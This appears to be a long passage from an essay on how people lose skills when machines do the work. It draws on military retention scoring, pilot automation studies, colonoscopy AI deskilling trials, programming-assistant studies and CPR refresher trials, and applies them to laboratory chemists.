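Rose, Radtke and colleagues (1985) built a questionnaire to predict how quickly people forget a task, because the Army lacked the resources to measure forgetting for every task. Their *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* gives ten questions, each with a fixed score for every answer. Someone who knows the task answers the questions and adds up the scores, and a higher total predicts slower forgetting.

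The manual then converts the total into the percentage of a unit that could still do the task correctly. With S for the total score and w for the weeks since the last correct performance, the rule behind its tables is

percentage able = 100 × ((S − 80) / 100)^(w/8)

A task that scores 140 gives 60 per cent after eight weeks and 36 per cent after sixteen, which is an exponential decline.

Rose and colleagues set the scores by finding the weights that best matched how many soldiers could do each of 54 infantry and basic-training tasks after two months. The ratings accounted for 79 per cent of the variation between tasks. When they then tried the method on the gun crews' 22 tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual pass rates was 0.91 at two months, 0.61 at four and 0.71 at six.

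The method was much better at ranking tasks than at predicting how many people would pass. At six months it predicted an average pass rate of 41 per cent, but the soldiers achieved 79 per cent. They had been practising between tests, and each retest was also practice, so the study barely tested the long-range predictions and the gap does not prove the curve wrong.

The correlations at two and four months probably overstate the method's accuracy. Rose and colleagues called the gun-crew results a "true" test because they had not used those tasks to develop the scores, but they had chosen their forgetting curve from several dozen candidates for its fit to the gun crews' first two retests. They also added a question about time limits after finding that their predictions for timed tasks were too high, and recalculated the weights with the artillery tasks included.

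### Scoring a quench by hand

Suppose the chemist beside the failed synthesis line has to quench the remaining reagent by hand. This invented procedure has nine steps, from closing the reagent valve and checking the coolant and vent to adding the quench in portions and testing that no reagent is left. The table shows scores for doing the task from memory and with a checklist that would be rated "very good" under the method, meaning that the chemist needs only a little more information than it contains.

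| Question | Possible scores | From memory | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a job or memory aid? | yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| How good is it? | excellent 56, very good 25, marginal 2, poor 1 | skipped | 25 |
| How many steps? | one 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Must they follow a set order? | none 10, all 5, some 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Can you tell from the task itself that you are doing it right? | all steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 11 | 11 |
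| Is there a time limit? | none 40, easy to meet 35, hard to meet 0 | 35 | 35 |
| How much thinking does it take? | almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 28 | 28 |
| How many facts must you memorise? | none 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more 0 | 13 | 18 |
| How hard are they to remember? | nothing to remember 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 | 31 |
| How much motor skill does it take? | none 2, small 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 0 | 0 |
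| **Total** | | **116** | **166** |

The thermometer responds to each portion of quench, but a closed vent may give no early warning, so the task itself gives the chemist feedback on only a few steps. The facts to remember are the temperature limit, the size of each portion, the waiting time and the choice of quench. The checklist supplies most of these, so it raises the memory scores as well as adding points of its own.

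| Weeks since last practice | Able to do it from memory | Able to do it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36% | 86% |
| 26 | 4% | 61% |
| 52 | under 1% | 38% |

A badly written checklist would hardly help. One that the method rates "poor" adds two points in all to the score, which raises the eight-week prediction only from 36 to 38 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the rater's judgement. If the rater classes deciding when to add the next portion as complex thinking instead of simple, the score for working from memory falls to 91 and the eight-week prediction to 11 per cent.

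These percentages come from young soldiers who had learned most tasks recently, so they are not forecasts for a chemist. The exponential curve may also overestimate forgetting over a whole year. The scores for checklists are particularly uncertain. Of the 54 tasks that Rose and colleagues first used, 49 had no job aid and none had an excellent one, so they assigned those scores by judgement. The mechanics who used manuals are better evidence that written instructions prevent errors, but they worked more slowly, which matters when a vessel is heating up. The instructions also have to be usable during the task. The gun crews found it nearly impossible to keep a manual open and readable while working on the breech with both hands, and a chemist in gloves would have the same trouble with a ring binder.

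A laboratory can best use the method to rank its tasks and see what makes each one vulnerable to skill decay. In the quench, most of the avoidable risk comes from the facts the chemist has to remember, and very little comes from the pouring.

### Pipetting, aseptic technique and microscopy

Tatel sorted tasks into medical and dental, sporting, military and transport, miscellaneous, and "laboratory" tasks, which are artificial tasks devised for psychology experiments. No category covers bench science, so the pooled rates cannot show how fast a technician loses a particular bench skill. Medical and dental tasks are the closest, because many of them also require a steady hand. Any ranking of bench skills based on this evidence is a prediction from the features of each task, and a laboratory would need to check it on its own staff.

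The physical skill of pipetting should fade slowly, because the movement is short, a technician may repeat it hundreds of times a day, and a badly filled tip is often visible. Knowing how to handle a thick or volatile liquid is more likely to fade. A small, consistent error in volume is also hard to see, so a technician may not notice making one until somebody weighs what the pipette delivers.

Aseptic technique, the precautions that keep microbes out of a culture, seems more prone to decay. It consists largely of separate steps, and a technician who brushes the neck of a bottle with a sleeve sees nothing wrong until the culture turns cloudy days later. Someone returning after a long break could repeat this mistake all afternoon without noticing.

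Microscopy combines several skills that may fade at different rates. Focusing is a continuous task, and the image shows immediately whether it is working. Aligning the light source is a sequence of steps, and mistakes in some of them dull the image only slightly. Recognising an abnormal cell resembles the vehicle-naming task that every infantryman failed after two months.

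## What happens to skills when a machine does the work

Most experiments on skill decay involve people who stopped doing a task altogether, but staff in an automated laboratory usually still see the task being done. A chemist who last did the manual addition a year ago may have watched the robotic line do it two hundred times since then. Each run was a chance to predict the next temperature reading or notice the pump slowing down. Watching gave no manual practice, but it could have exercised the cognitive part of the job, though only if the chemist followed along.

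This makes a supervisor's retention interval hard to define. It is one year for handling the reagent, but it could be a day or a year for working out what the process should do next, and nobody can tell which from the robot's run log.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline crews are supposed to follow what the flight computer is doing and check its work. When it calculates where to begin the descent, for example, they are expected to make a rough calculation of their own. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined what pilots could still do after years of this kind of supervision. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours. The pilots had spent 73 per cent of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks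 the aircraft's position and steers it from one waypoint to the next.

The pilots flew a 747-400 simulator into an airport new to most of them, and the researchers varied how much automation they had. In one condition the autopilot flew. In another, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that shows which control input to make. In the hardest condition, they flew using only the basic instruments. Separately, the researchers removed the flight computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out orders but gave no advice. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else.

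The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids switched off. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets on autopilot, 11 with the flight director and 7 on basic instruments, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

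Navigation was much worse. Once the flight computer was gone, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without an error. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but the pilots lost track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final course printed on the chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation. Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same split between handling and thinking in people who had stopped flying completely.

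The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong and 13 diagnosed the problem, but 12 followed the faulty reading more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five of those 12 had not looked at the other altimeters. The other seven had, but perhaps too late. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

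Mind-wandering is a possible explanation. The pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time on basic instruments. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76), but their hand flying was no less accurate. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who habitually stop following the flight when the automation is on lose cognitive skills they would have kept by following it.

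A single test of 16 people can't support that inference. With so few pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83. There were no earlier scores, so some pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon, and the only evidence that they once trained thoroughly is their own recollection. There was also no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating without a computer. Volunteers may be more confident, or more worried about their skills, than other pilots. The researchers recorded the wandering thoughts on the same day as the errors, so someone who is easily distracted could have made those errors during the test without having lost any skill over the years.

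The instrument faults are even harder to interpret. The pilots did not know that the warning system was off, and the absence of a warning is normally a reason to believe the instruments. A chemist who trusts a temperature reading because no alarm has sounded is making the same reasonable inference, and may also be wrong.

Other studies show that hand-flying suffers from lack of practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) reported that airline pilots' manual performance depended on how much they had recently flown by hand. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice at landing, followed the guidance beam to the runway less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets,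 but the difference between the groups was in the direction expected if skills decline without practice.

These findings are compatible with Casner's because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in service, and a pilot can become noticeably less precise while staying within 300 feet of the right altitude. How much a loss of precision matters in a laboratory depends on the tolerance of the task. A chemist who has become slightly less precise can still move racks safely, but may not be able to keep the temperature of an exothermic addition within a band of two degrees.

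### Doctors who had AI on some days

A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors judge its quality partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to doctors' unaided performance after such a system was introduced.

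Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

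The AI was assigned by date, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres filled the free capacity from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, so they could not check whether the busier doctors had hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, also raises the missing times and thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result after adjustment. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomised to an unaided examination.

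Deskilling may not be the whole explanation for the study's results. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own detection had fallen and that the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate its benefit, because the unaided doctors have got worse. But the figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

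Even if the drop was real, it was probably not skill decay in the strict sense. The doctors kept examining patients unaided, doing so 648 times in the second period against 734 times with AI, so their retention intervals were probably only days. People who had done the task for decades are unlikely to have forgotten how to see a polyp in that time. Budzyń and colleagues propose that reliance on the AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' gaze travelled less far across the screen when AI was in use.

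The journal printed several letters in response. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They said this would be harmful only if nobody preserved the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the study had not counted sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions. They called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real.

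A later study did not reproduce the fall estimated in Poland. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3 per cent before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding such a polyp runs from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for which doctor had done each examination.

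Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. They suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. Their own design could also have hidden a short-lived loss. The experienced doctors averaged 174 examinations each in the final phase, so a poor first week would barely affect the phase average, just as the average of a 25-run retest hid the loss in the Delft flying experiment.

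A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms, so that doctors worked with and without it over the same three years. Unaided detection did not decline. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, and the two groups of patients may have differed. The unaided group had more invasive cancers (1.8 against 0.7 per cent). In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and they too urge caution. The Polish result therefore remains a warning from one before-and-after comparison, and two larger studies are evidence against it.

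### Accountants and programmers

Skill loss can go unnoticed while the machine keeps working. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm whose managers withdrew the software that handled the accounts for its fixed assets, such as equipment. The automation had seemed effective, but withdrawing it disrupted the accountants' daily work and the firm's processes, and the staff had to find ways to cope until they recovered. The researchers conclude that the software had deskilled the accountants, and that this became apparent only after it was gone.

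This case is closer to a failed laboratory line than the colonoscopy studies are, because staff had to take over the whole task. However, it comes from a single firm, and disruption is not a measure of individual skill. A department can struggle because staff have forgotten the work, some never learned it, or the old files and templates are gone.

A randomised trial at Anthropic, an AI company, is sometimes cited as further evidence that AI erodes skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this and similar trials, gives the difference as d = 0.74. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

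The trial measured learning rather than decay, because the programmers had no skill with the library to begin with. The result is relevant to a chemist hired after the robots arrived, but it provides no estimate of how much skill a chemist who had done the addition by hand for five years would lose.

Even the effect on learning depends on how people use the assistant. In Shen and Tamkin's recordings, programmers who delegated the work tended to learn less than those who engaged with the AI's answers, though the programmers chose for themselves how to work. The same review describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts.

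### Lost skill, lapsed attention and reduced effort

Someone who takes over badly from a machine may have lost the skill. They may also not have been paying attention when the machine failed, so they started late and without knowing the current state of the work. Or they may have tried less hard because they expected the machine to start working again or to catch their mistakes. Any of these could have caused the pilots' navigation errors. The Polish result looks more like reduced effort or attention, if the AI caused it at all.

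The two problems need different remedies. Practice restores a lost skill, but it does little for a skilled chemist who was reading email when the circulator stopped. That chemist needs an earlier alarm and some time to get oriented.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would test chemists on the manual addition before any automation, then randomly assign them to keep doing it by hand or to supervise a robot that does it. After a year, the researchers would randomly assign each person within each group to one of three tests. Some chemists would be called without warning to a half-finished addition. Others would get 20 minutes' notice and access to the process data. The rest would get the same notice and a good reason to do well, such as a bonus.

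In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of chemists who complete the addition within the temperature limits.

| Test after one year | Kept working by hand | Supervised the robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 minutes' notice | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Notice and a bonus | 90 | 80 | 10 |

Advance notice halves the gap, so about 15 points came from inattention and not knowing the state of the process. The bonus removes another 5, which came from lack of effort. The last 10 points are the best estimate of lost skill, which the supervisors should recover over a few practice runs. This division is approximate, because a chemist with 20 minutes' notice can also refresh their memory of the steps.

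No single laboratory could run this experiment at full size. Distinguishing a 60 per cent pass rate from a 75 per cent pass rate with the usual statistical power takes about 150 people in each of those two groups. Several laboratories would have to pool their staff, or the experimenters would have to score performance on a finer scale than pass or fail.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used parts of such a design. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but the researchers could account for this because the first phase measured initial ability. The pilot study had no such measure.

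### When lower skill leads to more reliance

The causes can also reinforce each other. A chemist who feels rusty may leave a task to the robot and so lose more skill. When a minor error stops the line, that chemist may wait for an engineer, while a more practised colleague would finish the step by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues returned to automated accounting work in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), whose title describes this pattern.

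Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, expresses the loop in two equations. Competence, C, is how well a person could do the task if the tool were taken away. Reliance, x, is the share of steps that the person hands to the tool. Availability, a, is how readily the tool can be used. All three run from 0 to 1. With C in place of Krakauer's Greek iota, the equations are

rate of change of C = r(1 − x)(C_max − C) − μxC

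rate of change of x = βaσ(C_t − C)(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x

In the equation for competence, people improve by doing steps themselves, up to a ceiling C_max, and get worse by handing steps over. In the equation for reliance, people hand over more when the tool is available and their competence has dropped below a threshold, C_t. The function σ rises smoothly from near 0 when competence is well above the threshold to near 1 when it is well below. People hand over less when the tool is unavailable, and their reliance also declines at a small constant rate, ε.

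| Symbol | Meaning | Value used | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | speed of building competence | 1.0 | pilots' recent practice; abacus training |
| μ | speed of losing competence | 1.2 | the 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay |
| β | pull of an available tool | 3.0 | experiments on handing mental work to devices |
| C_t | competence below which people are tempted | 0.5 | the same experiments |
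| C_max | ceiling on competence | 1.0 | maps compared with satellite navigation |
| α, ε | speed of giving the tool up | 1.0, 0.1 | none |
| Steepness of σ | sharpness of the switch | 12 | none |

With these values and availability at 0.6, competence can settle at either 0.99 or 0.19. Two chemists with the same robot could therefore differ permanently in competence. One who learned the addition by hand first would rarely hand over a step unnecessarily, while one who started with the robot and never rose above the temptation threshold would rely on it almost completely.

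Someone who starts with no competence stays dependent if availability is above about 0.38. A well-trained person stays competent until availability reaches about 0.87, then loses that competence. Lowering availability to 0.8 does not restore it, because recovery begins only below about 0.38. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is the model's most important prediction for anyone planning refreshers. It implies that slightly reducing automation would do little for staff who have already become dependent.

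The evidence for those numbers is thin. Krakauer fitted a curve to the 1998 meta-analysis and found that cognitive skills take about 48 days to reach half of their eventual loss, and physical skills about 106. But the equations use a μ of 1.2 per unit of time, with no stated length for the unit and no derivation from those half-lives. The meta-analysis also covers people who had stopped the task altogether. Applying it to people who hand steps to a tool assumes that skills decay as much when supervising a task as when away from it, and the pilot study casts doubt on that assumption.

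The thresholds are also sensitive to r. With the baseline values, people build competence slightly more slowly than they lose it, but people usually relearn an old skill quickly, as the beginners in the Delft experiment did. Raising r from 1 to 3 moves the lower threshold from 0.38 to about 0.67 and removes the upper threshold, so a competent person would stay competent even with the tool always available.

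Some of the evidence fits the model less well than Krakauer suggests. Krakauer uses the pilots in *Flying the Needles* as an example of untrained users whose competence collapses at low tool availability, but they were qualified airline pilots. Krakauer also cites Casner and colleagues for a cycle in which pilots lose confidence and so prefer automation, but their study measured neither confidence nor preference. Krakauer acknowledges that support for the two stable states is only correlational, and proposes testing them directly by raising a tool's availability until people's unaided competence collapses, then lowering it to see at what level competence returns.

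Even with better numbers, the model would describe only some laboratory work. In the model, each person chooses at each step whether to hand the work to the machine. On a fully automated line, managers made that choice when they bought the robots, so chemists lose practice whether or not they are tempted to hand over the task. The loop applies more directly to optional interventions, such as clearing an error by hand.

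The ceiling C_max has a similar limit, because the model covers only people who always work with the tool. Krakauer calls this ceiling transparency, meaning how much of the tool's working a user can reconstruct, and in the model an opaque tool eventually erodes even an expert's skill. That is plausible for a chemist who learns only by watching, since an automated line that plots temperature and pump rate gives them far more to follow than one that shows only a green light. But a chemist who practises the addition by hand learns from the vessel, and an opaque robot doesn't limit what they can learn that way.

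## How practice restores and preserves a skill

As the early typing studies found, people need less practice to regain a skill than to learn it. Psychologists call the proportion saved "savings":

savings = 1 − (practice needed to relearn ÷ practice needed to learn)

In the Delft flying experiment, the group that had six months off showed a saving of roughly three-quarters in relearning pitch control, though this figure comes from 13 people and one task.

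One explanation is that practice restores access to a skill that is still in memory. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, describe a theory by the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, in which learned material stays in long-term memory and people lose only their access to it. Newer material competes with the old, and people most easily recall what they have recalled recently. According to this theory, a year of clearing robot error messages makes the manual procedure harder to recall, and a few attempts at the procedure make it easier again.

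Quick relearning helps little when someone must take over immediately. Even though it relearned quickly, the Delft group needed about four minutes at the controls to halve its remaining error. A chemist who takes over a warming vessel would spend those four minutes relearning on the live batch. Relearning also depends on repetition, and the chemist gets only one attempt at a step such as opening the vent.

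Savings in relearning are useful when the process can wait. If the chemist can safely hold the vessel cold for an hour, there is time to rehearse the addition with water in a spare flask. Staff can also practise the day before a planned shutdown of the robots. If the automation fails unexpectedly and the process can't wait, staff need to have practised already.

### Occasional practice during the gap

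Some of the studies in Tatel's meta-analysis let people perform the task now and then between the end of training and the retest. Tatel fitted separate lines for accuracy with and without such opportunities:

without practice: predicted change = −0.21 − 0.08 × months

with occasional practice: predicted change = −0.80 − 0.02 × months

The monthly loss is only a quarter as large with occasional practice as without it. The lines for the two conditions also start at different points, so the monthly loss alone does not fully describe the difference between them.

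| Months since training | Predicted change, no practice | Predicted change, occasional practice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| 6 | −0.69 | −0.92 |
| 12 | −1.17 | −1.04 |

By these equations, people who had practised occasionally were worse off than those who had not until almost ten months had passed. The studies that allowed practice probably involved different tasks or different people, so their participants lost more skill early on for reasons unrelated to practice. If so, those differences could also explain part of the flatter slope.

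Only 83 of the 829 accuracy results came from studies with occasional practice. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in slopes runs from 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations a month, so the true benefit could be small or could be large enough to cancel the monthly loss. Scores that combined speed and accuracy showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant, and speed alone showed almost no difference. Tatel concludes that practice opportunities probably slow the decline. Laboratories cannot use this comparison to decide how often staff should practise, because that requires experiments that randomly assign people to different amounts of practice.

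### Spreading practice out

The spacing effect is the benefit of dividing a given amount of practice into separate sessions instead of doing it all at once. It is one of the best-established findings about memory for words and facts, but the evidence for physical skills is patchier. In a 1962 experiment by Fleishman and Parker, described in MITRE's review, people who trained on a complex tracking task in one block performed about as well a week later as people who spread their training out. A difference may have been hard to detect after only a week, since participants kept most of their tracking ability for over a year.

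*Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)* (Yeung, Djarv and colleagues, 2020) reviews more recent comparisons for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, whose evidence reviews inform national guidelines. In one trial, ambulance staff took a course on resuscitating children either in four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at ventilating with a bag and mask and at inserting a needle into bone, but no better at chest compressions. On a 33-question test, the two-day group's average fell from 31.1 to 29.6 and the weekly group's from 30.3 to 29.7, so the two-day group forgot more but finished with almost the same score.

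Another trial seems at first to contradict the spacing effect. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four training sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines chest compressions with breaths for someone whose heart has stopped. Each session began with a test, before any coaching or feedback, and the pass mark was 75 per cent. The table shows average scores on these tests for the 396 students who finished.

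| Gap between sessions | Compressions, session 1 | Compressions, session 4 | Breaths, session 1 | Breaths, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 61.7 | 90.0 | 18.4 | 88.1 |
| 1 week | 54.9 | 87.8 | 15.9 | 85.1 |
| 1 month | 54.8 | 83.2 | 18.1 | 78.2 |
| 3 months | 59.6 | 80.6 | 22.8 | 68.1 |

Students with shorter gaps between sessions improved faster. But the daily group took its fourth test one day after practising, and the quarterly group took it three months after. The researchers would have had to test everyone after the same final gap to compare how well the schedules preserve a skill. The trial does show that beginners reach a good standard sooner when they can correct a mistake the next day. A laboratory training a chemist who has never done the addition by hand could reasonably put the first few sessions close together and lengthen the gaps afterwards.

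In the first column of compression scores, the students' average was a failing score, even though they all held a current life-support certificate.

### Resuscitation practice every month or every year

CPR resembles an emergency quench. Most people who learn either skill seldom use it, the need comes without warning, and both demand physical precision as well as memory. Hospitals have therefore tested practice schedules for CPR more thoroughly than anyone has for laboratory work.

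*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest comparison of practice intervals. The researchers randomly assigned nurses to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, nurses made two-minute attempts on a manikin, with a visual display and a coach, until they achieved "excellent" CPR or had tried three times. Excellent CPR had to meet each of three criteria in at least 90 per cent of compressions: a depth of 50 to 60 millimetres, a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and full chest recoil. Everyone took the same test after 12 months.

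| Practice interval | People tested | Achieved excellent CPR | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| 3 months | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| 6 months | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| 12 months | 48 | 7 | 15% |

People who practised monthly did much better than those on any other schedule, and the differences between the other three schedules are small enough to be due to chance. The trial does not isolate the effect of spacing, because the monthly group had also practised more in total and more recently. That hardly matters for a laboratory deciding how often to run refreshers, since running them more often always makes practice both greater in total and more recent.

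The drop-outs matter more, because the monthly group lost the most people and those who stayed may have been the keenest. If it had started with 47 members, about as many as finished in each of the other groups, and everyone who left would have failed, its pass rate would have been 15 out of 47, or 32 per cent. That is not clearly better than quarterly practice. The assumption that every drop-out would have failed is deliberately harsh, but it shows that the monthly group's advantage could depend largely on who stayed.

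A second trial also supports monthly practice. Lin and colleagues, whose results Yeung and colleagues report, gave emergency department staff either monthly practice or none after the initial course. A year later, 25 of 46 people in the monthly group achieved excellent CPR, compared with 6 of 41 in the other group. The results closely match those of the first trial. In both trials, over 40 per cent of people who practised every month still missed the standard. The standard was demanding, and many of them were probably close to it, but a laboratory should not assume that monthly practice makes everyone ready.

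Practice also sped up responses. Sullivan and colleagues gave hospital nurses 15-minute CPR sessions at their workplace. The median nurse took 33 seconds to begin compressions with standard training alone, 21 seconds with a session every six months, 14 with one every three months, and 13 with one every two months. Most of the gain had come by the three-month interval, but Anderson and colleagues found that three-monthly practice achieved little. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Starting promptly requires a nurse to recognise the situation and remember what to do, whereas excellent CPR requires sustained physical accuracy.

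Even a single refresher can help. Nishiyama and colleagues taught members of the public CPR in 45 minutes and gave half of them a 15-minute refresher six months later. At one year, the refreshed group performed an average of 69 correct compressions in two minutes, compared with 36 for the others, but was not significantly quicker to start.

Newer trials have not established the best interval between practice sessions. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) found no difference between practising every three months and every six, with average overall scores of 96.4 and 94.7 per cent. Both groups scored higher than at the start, and the researchers suggest that six months may be enough. However, they used an average score as their standard, which is easier to meet than excellence on three measures at once, and finding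 no difference does not show that the two schedules are equivalent.

*Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* (2026) compared short, frequent sessions with one full day a year in 35 emergency medical staff. After 12 months, assessors rated the frequent-training group 4.7 out of 5 and the annual group 4.2. The gap was widest for non-technical skills, at 4.8 against 3.9. The trial was small, but this result is encouraging for laboratories where two or three people would have to manage a failure together.

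Almost all of this evidence comes from manikins. Yeung and colleagues found no eligible study of performance in real resuscitations, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They describe one hospital study in which staff practised newborn resuscitation for three to five minutes a week. Deaths within 24 hours of birth fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per thousand, but the study only compared death rates before and after the practice began, so other improvements in care could have contributed.

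Current guidance favours frequent practice but does not set a single interval. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025) gives booster sessions its strongest class of recommendation for people who learned resuscitation in one block, and calls spaced courses a reasonable alternative to block courses. It also warns that attendance falls as sessions become more frequent. The Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* (Lockey, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) also recommends spaced learning, along with frequent assessments that give instructors specific points to correct.

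The CPR evidence supports short, repeated practice in laboratories more strongly than it supports a one-month interval. CPR involves the same few movements every time, and a manikin measures each one instantly. Quenching a reaction takes more steps, varies with the chemistry and is seldom scored by a device. These differences could make the right interval longer or shorter, and a laboratory can find the right one only by testing its own staff before each refresher.

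### Restarting a simulated plant

In the studies closest to restarting a laboratory process by hand, Frank and Kluge taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. To separate the waste into clean water and gas, the students had to open valves, wait for tanks to fill and switch on heaters in the right order and at the right times. The better they did this, the more purified product they produced. They also had to check a tank level at regular intervals, so that the start-up never had their full attention.

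The researchers ran three experiments with 80 students each. In the first, students had three minutes to complete the start-up, a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the last steps depended on which of two temperature conditions occurred. In the third, students ran the 13 steps while adjusting another part of the plant whenever a tank became too full or too empty. A chemist who adds reagent while keeping the coolant under control faces something like the third task.

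Students trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, they had one of three refreshers, each lasting about half an hour, or none:

- **Practice:** four start-ups, with the manual available.
- **Skill test:** one start-up alone with the experimenter, without the manual, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it.
- **Mental rehearsal:** written exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order, filling in missing settings and finding errors in a sequence. Students checked their own answers but did not operate the plant.

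In the third week, everyone started the plant without help, and the researchers scored the first attempt. The table gives the average share of possible mistakes that students made and the litres they produced.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence depending on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26%, 207 l | 35%, 106 l | 35%, 294 l |
| Skill test | 39%, 135 l | 60%, 160 l | 48%, 159 l |
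| Mental rehearsal | 42%, 113 l | 60%, under 1 l | 43%, 157 l |
| None | 53%, 83 l | 67%, 19 l | 64%, 44 l |

The students without a refresher had averaged 337, 396 and 490 litres at the end of training, so they appear to have lost most of their ability in two weeks. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four training attempts with a single attempt afterwards. Even so, many students could no longer get the plant running properly.

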